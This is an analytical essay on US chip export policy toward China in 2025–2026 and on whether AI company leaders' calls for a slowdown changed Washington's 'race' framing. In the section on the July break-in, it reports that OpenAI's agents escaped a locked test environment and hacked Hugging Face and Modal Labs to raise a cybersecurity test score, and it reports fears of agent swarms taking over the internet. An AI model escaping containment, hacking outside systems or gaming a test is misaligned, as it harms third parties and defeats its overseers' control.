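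That month the administration tightened a different part of the controls. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers in other countries to use American chips without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, sellers have needed a license to supply a data center that they know provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 of these units, so about 570 chips near that limit would reach the threshold. The new rule also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally removes most of the diffusion rule.

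The decisions on the diffusion rule and the H200 can therefore fairly be called reversals, but chip policy as a whole was not reversed. Nvidia's best chips stayed off-limits to China throughout. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that a licensing requirement from 2023 still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). Morrison Foerster, a law firm, sees a trend towards tighter controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

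### The argument for selling

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, Trump's AI advisers, supplied much of the reasoning for the new approach, starting from their doubt that AGI was imminent. If AGI is not imminent, no country is about to gain a permanent lead, and being a few months ahead matters about as much as it does in any other industry.

In that case, customers are a more lasting advantage. Companies that build their data centers and software around American chips will find it expensive to switch, and their governments will have a reason to accept American standards. Sacks therefore defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States had a duty to promote its technological leadership as well as protect it.

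This reasoning leads easily to opposing the diffusion rule. A country that can't buy enough American chips may turn to Huawei, so a rule meant to preserve America's lead could drive customers away. Sacks applied the same reasoning to China itself. According to Transformer, he argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

That last step is the weakest, because someone can accept everything before it and still refuse to sell to China. The Action Plan came close to that position, proposing to export American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American AI alliance while denying advanced computing to "foreign adversaries". It also recommended new controls on the components of chip-making machines. Besides, China might want its own chips whatever Nvidia offered. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China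 Export Review Process Eased by the US*, notes that Sacks himself said China was "rejecting" the H200.

Krishnan's claim that events had disproved the idea of imminent AGI now looks premature, given how fast AI has advanced since. But it helps explain what officials did in 2025, because the sales looked much less dangerous to people who did not expect anyone to gain a permanent lead.

The fees fit neither theory very well. If H200s endanger national security, a 25 percent payment does not make them safer. If selling them helps America win, the fee hinders that by raising their price. Trump may have cared more about the revenue and the deal than about either theory of AGI.

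### The same words for opposite decisions

Officials justified both restrictions and sales in the language of leadership and dominance:

| Date | Decision | Official language |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Hold China as far behind as possible in chips | "as large of a lead as possible" |
| May 2025 | Withdraw the diffusion rule | "maintain global AI dominance" |
| January 2026 | Consider H200 sales to China | "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" |
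| November 2026 | Restrict China's use of chips abroad | "the global leader in advanced computing" |

The last quotation comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in September 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The November rule therefore refers to "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule's title does not mean that officials had come to believe in superintelligence. The sudden increase in mentions of superintelligence in government documents is mostly due to the change of name.

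Critics of the H200 decision also spoke of national security. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, report that many of them, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accused Trump of "selling out". Babic and Wong think AI is more like a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The stag stands partly for preventing mistakes that would hurt both countries. The main dispute in Washington was whether selling chips would help the United States beat China, which left little room for the idea of working together.

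The two administrations used similar language for different purposes, which is fair evidence that the language had more than one sufficient cause. Some of Biden's officials feared that China might reach AGI first, while Trump's wanted to win export markets, and either motive was enough to support talk of a race. Both motives were also present under both presidents. Anthropic continued to argue for keeping a large lead after Trump took office, and Nvidia had objected to the export controls while Biden was president.

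But the language may have survived partly because it committed no one to a particular policy. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, notes that American leaders mean different things by winning. Some mean a breakthrough that gives one country lasting dominance, which calls for speed. Others want to spread technology with American values built in, which calls for exports. A third group hopes to shape international controls, which calls for diplomacy. Drexel thinks the first idea still gets too much attention in Washington, so the doubts of Sacks and Krishnan did not take AGI out of the debate. An official who disagreed with Biden about all of this could still say "race" and had little to gain from dropping the word.

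### Who changed the policy

Trump's decisions on chips are much better evidence that individuals mattered. China was as much of a rival in December 2025 as it had been a year earlier, and there was still no authority above either government. Those conditions therefore can't have determined whether Washington would sell China the H200 chip.

The law did not determine the policy either. The January rule, which loosened the controls, and the November rule, which tightened them, both rely on the Export Control Reform Act. Congress passed it as part of the 2018 defense act, which also made competition with China a principal priority. Congress gave the executive branch the power to restrict exports and a great deal of freedom in how to use it.

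The change of president does not explain every shift in policy, however. The same president halted sales of the H20 and allowed them again three months later, with much the same team, so something other than a change of officials must have changed his mind. Nvidia's lobbying is the most obvious explanation.

The tightening of November 2026 also happened without a change of president. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after reports of an affair with a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplied computing power to Chinese firms. Nvidia reinstated him later that month. The US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the new rule as the first policy response to the scandal. Without the reports about Huang, the administration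 might have left the loophole open for much longer.

Commerce issued the rule, but according to its own press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he was frustrated by Commerce's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The rules American companies faced therefore depended partly on which Trump official was in control.

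An under secretary other than Kessler would probably have approved the sales too, though perhaps more slowly, because Trump had already announced the H200 policy. Bessent did not want a return to Biden's policy either. On November 20, the day after the new rule took effect, he said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

### DeepSeek, the new officials and Nvidia

Several other things changed in January 2025, or were already pushing in the same direction, which makes the test less clean than it looks.

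DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office. Chuck Schumer's remark about Sputnik suggests that the model would have prompted talk of a race under any president. Without R1, race talk might have weakened in 2025, so its survival doesn't prove that the older causes were still strong enough to sustain it on their own.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 was released, so the model's success can hardly explain the change in policy. Sacks said afterward that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies. Dario Amodei drew the opposite lesson about government restrictions and called for stronger export controls on chips.

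The computing power needed to match a given model halves about every eight months, according to CNAS's report on global computing. A company with a quarter of its rival's computing power should therefore be able to match the rival's current model in about 16 months, other things being equal. That delay could support both views of the race. It could be decisive if the first country to AGI gains permanent dominance, but if the countries are competing for customers, a cheaper model that arrives 16 months late can still win many of them.

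The new officials also came from companies and investors who already described AI as a race. Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI. Sacks had invested in Palantir and Meta. Trump had signed the 2018 defense act and taken action against Huawei. The election therefore replaced Biden's officials with people who were also very likely to talk about a race.

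Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking the structural explanation and the explanation by agency equally likely. A new administration has a 95 percent chance of keeping the race language under the structural explanation and a 50 percent chance under the explanation by agency. When the language survives, the probability of the structural explanation rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.50), or about 66 percent. But if the president has picked officials who already talk this way, the chance that the language survives under the explanation by agency is also high, perhaps 85 percent. The probability of the structural explanation then rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or about 53 percent.

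Sacks and Krishnan had been technology investors, a group that often favors exports and light regulation. Another Republican president with the same supporters might have appointed similar people and made similar decisions. If so, the 2025 policy changes reflect the influence of that coalition more than that of either man.

Nvidia wanted to sell to China throughout, so that alone can't explain why policy changed. It failed to stop Biden's controls in 2022 or the H20 ban in April 2025. By July it had got the ban reversed, after what Becher calls "intense lobbying" by Huang, including meetings at the White House and in Beijing. The lobbying worked only once it reached a president willing to be persuaded. The administration was also negotiating with China over trade that summer, and may have seen the chips as something to offer.

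Nvidia's $1 million gift to Trump's inauguration fund is much weaker evidence. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Sam Altman each gave the same amount, and the fund raised a record $239 million, so the gift can't explain why Nvidia in particular got its way.

### What a cleaner test would need

Ideally, officials would leave for reasons unrelated to AI or China, their successors would have no ties to the companies involved, and no model like R1 would appear at the same time.

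Close congressional elections might be the best substitute. When a candidate wins by a few hundred votes, luck plays a large part in the result. Researchers could find many close elections in which only one candidate had strong support from the technology industry, and compare what the winners said about AI with how they voted on chip exports. If winners with and without that support both talked about a race but voted differently, that would strongly support the distinction between language and policy. However, the results would apply to Congress, and presidents have made most decisions about chips.

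The most useful evidence about the White House would be what Trump's officials wrote in private before they took office. If Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios were already describing AI as a race with China, they probably brought the language with them. If they started only after taking office, the pressures of the job are a better explanation. Company leaders need a separate test because they kept the same jobs, and much the same message about China, after Trump's inauguration.

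## What happened when company leaders asked for a slowdown instead?

In September 2026, leaders of four of the biggest American AI companies said publicly that they should improve their models more slowly. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had spent the previous two years telling Washington that democracies had to stay ahead of China. Their change of message is the closest thing to a test of whether officials would have seen AGI differently if company leaders had described it another way.

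### From a break-in to a resignation

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and OpenAI paused training its models. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

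A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's, and the total soon passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. Its statement, reproduced in TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government".

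Amodei was still warning about China. Shortly before the letter appeared, Anthropic published its position on open-weights models, which anyone can download. Willison (2026) notes that Amodei used the occasion to warn that authoritarian governments might overtake the United States in building powerful models. Within days, he had said both that America must not lose the race and that everyone might need to slow the technology down.

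On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nine days later, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reported that the post had 172 million views. Like the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, the post described a race between companies, but it reached a far larger audience.

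### What Amodei asked for

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

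He argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He presented his new advice as a response to changes in the technology, and did not say that he had been wrong before.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this on its own.
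- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

China limits the second step. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". Slowing by more, he wrote, would let Chinese projects pull ahead and endanger national security.

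That limit is tight. Graylin put the American lead at two or three months in spring 2026. Suppose it is three months, American companies slow to half speed, and Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after six months, by which time the slowdown has delayed American models by three months. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. A slowdown among democracies alone would provide at most three months, a quarter of the shorter period.

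The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead. Chip controls are Amodei's main way of lengthening the lead, so his argument for slowing down gave him another reason to support them. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he restated that position in a CBS interview about the essay, comparing the competition with China to the Cold War nuclear arms race and saying that America should not sell China advanced chips. He also wanted the two countries to agree on a "speed limit" for AI, or at least to promise not to use it to develop biological weapons.

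The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes Chinese companies would advance just as fast without new American models to learn from. They have often followed American releases and trained on American outputs. If half of their progress depended on American progress, halving the American pace would slow them to three-quarters speed. A year of this would shrink the lead by three months instead of six. The essay's warning about Chinese projects pulling ahead therefore depends partly on how independent those projects are, and the evidence on that is mixed.

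### Support from rivals

Three of Amodei's competitors backed him within nine hours of his essay's appearance at 10 a.m. on a Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had absorbed xAI, wrote at 11 a.m. that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and the details needed work.

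Altman went furthest in calling for diplomacy. In an interview with Fortune the day before the essay appeared, he suggested that Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. He then asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown. This was a large change from his 2017 pitch to intelligence officials about a secret Chinese program.

These endorsements were short posts. The leaders gave up little by posting them and had not agreed on what "slow" meant. But a chief executive who is alone in calling for restraint risks losing customers and investors to a competitor, and the endorsements removed that familiar obstacle because in September the main competitors were all calling for restraint.

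### How Washington and Beijing answered

That Saturday, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, was among those arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Late that night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their proposal was either an "election-season psyop" or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they govern.

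The dare was only partly fair. Anthropic had already committed to the first step, and Amodei had explained that companies would need government support for some agreements about pace. Sacks had a stronger argument about China, since Amodei accepted that too long a slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

Trump was much blunter, writing on September 14 that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", in the same post as his line about whoever wins AI. Around then he also called Jensen Huang, who was speaking on stage. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress."

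Members of Congress were more receptive, at least to the alarm. Some pleaded with Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, to keep the House in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. With the midterm elections 51 days away, Berkowitz thought legislators had noticed that they could win support by cracking down on AI. But these were calls for domestic rules, which members could make without changing their minds about China.

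The Chinese government did not welcome the proposal either. On the day of Trump's post, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper "sound global AI governance". George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Fortune that Xi was unhappy with American attempts to contain Chinese technology and would follow his own agenda. Many people in China saw the call for a slowdown as another such attempt, like the chip controls.

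Even people who favor cooperation objected to how Amodei had put it. Babic, of the University of Hong Kong, who had argued alongside Wong that countries should stop seeing AI as a race, called the essay "self-serving editorializing" that conveniently appeared as the American lead was shrinking. An American audience would hardly have listened to Amodei without his position on chips, but that position made his offer look to a Chinese audience like a request to stay in second place.

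American critics were also suspicious of the company's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. A slowdown can suit whoever is ahead, but calling for one could also have cost Anthropic a great deal if investors had taken the call seriously, so the timing doesn't settle whether Amodei was sincere. Karpf's main complaint was that AI companies should not police themselves, whatever their leaders believe.

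### The summit and the White House accord

Xi arrived in Washington for a three-day summit less than two weeks after the essay. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, compares the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" but notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said the dialogue would next meet by November.

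CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel and also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthroughs but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Neither side agreed to slow anything down. Still, by the end of 2024 Biden's officials had produced only one round of formal talks and one sentence about nuclear weapons. Trump talked more about winning than they had, but he now had a standing dialogue.

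Three days after the summit ended, Trump signed a one-page safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. He called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation. The agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated it as the solution and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

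The companies also promised to keep their systems from hacking into others "in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That promise directly addresses the July break-in. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, two weeks after he wrote that the president was the only guardrail the country needed. He did not call this a change of mind, and in the same appearance he defended building data centers quickly.

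### The November plan

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and a broader power to pace the most advanced models. The limit on self-improvement would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version of this "speed limit" to itself.

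The second essay is even clearer about China. Amodei summarized his third step as seeking coordination with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for the incident channel but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", a view consistent with his essays of 2024 and 2025.

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, according to *AI leaders beg*, a December article in Axios. The proposals' prospects may depend more on the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Any bill they pass would still need Trump's signature or enough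 votes to override a veto.

By early December, the company leaders had got parts of what they wanted:

| Amodei's request | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside frontier companies | Anthropic was working with some; the accord's signers had promised outside evaluation |
| Limits on pace in democracies | No federal law; Anthropic had imposed a short waiting period on itself |
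| Coordination with China | A dialogue and an incident channel, but no limit on pace |
| Continued chip controls | Still in force, and tighter for data centers abroad |

### What moved, and what didn't

The race language did not weaken. Trump used it to reject the slowdown, and Sacks used it to argue that a slowdown was dangerous. Even Amodei described competition with China as a contest over who would pull ahead. At the summit the two presidents agreed to talk about "risks", so Washington used the shared-threat frame in an official agreement with China. That frame remained secondary, as it had been under Biden.

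The leaders' effect on beliefs about AGI was mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind an AGI race. In his essays, Amodei strengthened the first, that AGI is feasible soon. He kept the assumptions that a nation's security depends on who leads and that a rival will keep going, but cast doubt on the assumption that whoever gets there first will control what it has built. An official who noticed only his warnings about speed could become more convinced that the US was in a race. Trump's slogan about winning AI suggests that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, although he had not explained what winning would mean. His administration's beliefs are harder to read because it often calls all AI "super intelligence".

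Policy changed the most. Trump accepted outside auditing and a channel to Beijing, neither of which he had offered in his post of September 14. Neither required much, however, since the accord was voluntary and no company had to delay a model because of the dialogue. The November tightening of chip rules was in line with what Amodei wanted, but the Megaspeed scandal explains it better than his essay does.

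### Did the leaders bring about the dialogue?

The company leaders may have helped bring about the incident channel, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Amodei published his essay on September 12, and the next weekend Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the channel in preparatory meetings with Chinese officials. The presidents announced it a week later.

But the two governments had been considering official talks on AI since the spring, with Bessent in charge on the American side. That was before the July break-in and months before any of the four leaders endorsed Amodei's plan. China also had its own reasons to talk. Paul Triolo told Fortune before the summit that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety", though Triolo thought any agreement was a long way off. The summit produced about what one would expect from talks already under way, and nothing on a common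 limit on speed, the one new thing the company leaders had asked for.

The accident may have done more than the essay to bring about the incident channel. After American AI agents broke into outside companies without being told to, each government had an obvious interest in being able to tell the other that an attack was unintentional. Altman and Amodei helped draw attention to the danger, but Bessent could have seen the need for a channel from the news.

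Drafts of the summit agenda would help settle the matter. If officials had proposed the channel by June, the company leaders deserve almost no credit for it. If it first appeared in August, the break-in is the more likely cause. The leaders' call would look important only if the channel first appeared after September 12, and even then Coxon's post would be a competing explanation. On the public record, the leaders probably made it easier for Trump to present the dialogue as a response to American concerns, but there is little sign that the dialogue would have failed without them.

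### Why the test is imperfect

Company leaders changed their message very late. By September 2026, Congress, two administrations and the companies themselves had been describing AI as a contest with China for years, and officials had built chip policy around that view. If the leaders had kept to their 2023 message, they would have been speaking to officials who had not yet decided what AGI meant. The experiment therefore shows how well the leaders could undo a belief they had helped to spread, which is probably harder than never spreading it.

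The break-in, Coxon's resignation, a local backlash against data centers, and upcoming elections all pushed in the same direction as the leaders' message at around the same time, as did public opinion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said slowing AI development would be good.

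The dialogue and the accord are hard to credit to the company leaders, because public alarm or the accident could have produced them anyway. The survival of the race language is more informative. Trump kept talking about winning despite the leaders' appeal and all the other pressures, so a change in the companies' message alone would presumably have had even less effect in the same month.

But the leaders had changed only part of their message. Amodei came close to arguing that neither country could safely win the race when he described a swarm of agents beyond anyone's control. He also warned that falling behind China would be a serious danger, and his opponents needed only that warning to make their case. The outcome therefore can't show what would have happened if the leaders had changed their message completely.

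Trump also had reason to resist a slowdown, because he regarded AI dominance as central to his legacy. His supporters had reason to dismiss the message when it came from Amodei, whom Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman". Altman, Hassabis and especially Musk were harder to dismiss, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's political action committee in 2025. The executives also had access to Trump, and several of them stood behind him on the White House driveway as he took questions about the accord.

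### Two ways to read September

On one reading, the race framing no longer depended on the people who had promoted it. In Lewis's example of the major and the sergeant, the soldiers follow the major whatever the sergeant shouts. Amodei and Altman looked like the major when they told Washington to race and it did, but it kept racing when they told it to slow down. By 2026, at least, the president's view of China mattered more than theirs, and many other people were ready to repeat the case for racing, as Sacks did that same day.

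This is good evidence that company leaders could no longer remove the race language by themselves, but weaker evidence that they never could have. People who help spread an idea may later be unable to stop it, and that failure doesn't show that the idea would have spread without them.

On the other reading, even a late and partial change helped. Trump went from ridiculing guardrails to signing an agreement on outside audits in 15 days, and American and Chinese officials gained a way to warn each other about runaway AI systems. Capoccia and Kelemen would count a period like this as a critical juncture if a larger change was possible, even though the race language soon returned. Four rival companies agreed on a direction in nine hours, and the same agreement in 2023, before their leaders had made China central to their case, might have achieved more.

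The first reading better explains the language, because Trump's words barely changed despite a great deal of pressure. The second is a plausible account of policy. The accord is better evidence for it than the dialogue, which had begun to take shape before the leaders spoke. The accord dealt with the same dangers as Amodei's essay and adopted a weak form of his first step. Because it concerned what American companies would do at home, Trump could accept some restraint without conceding anything to China.
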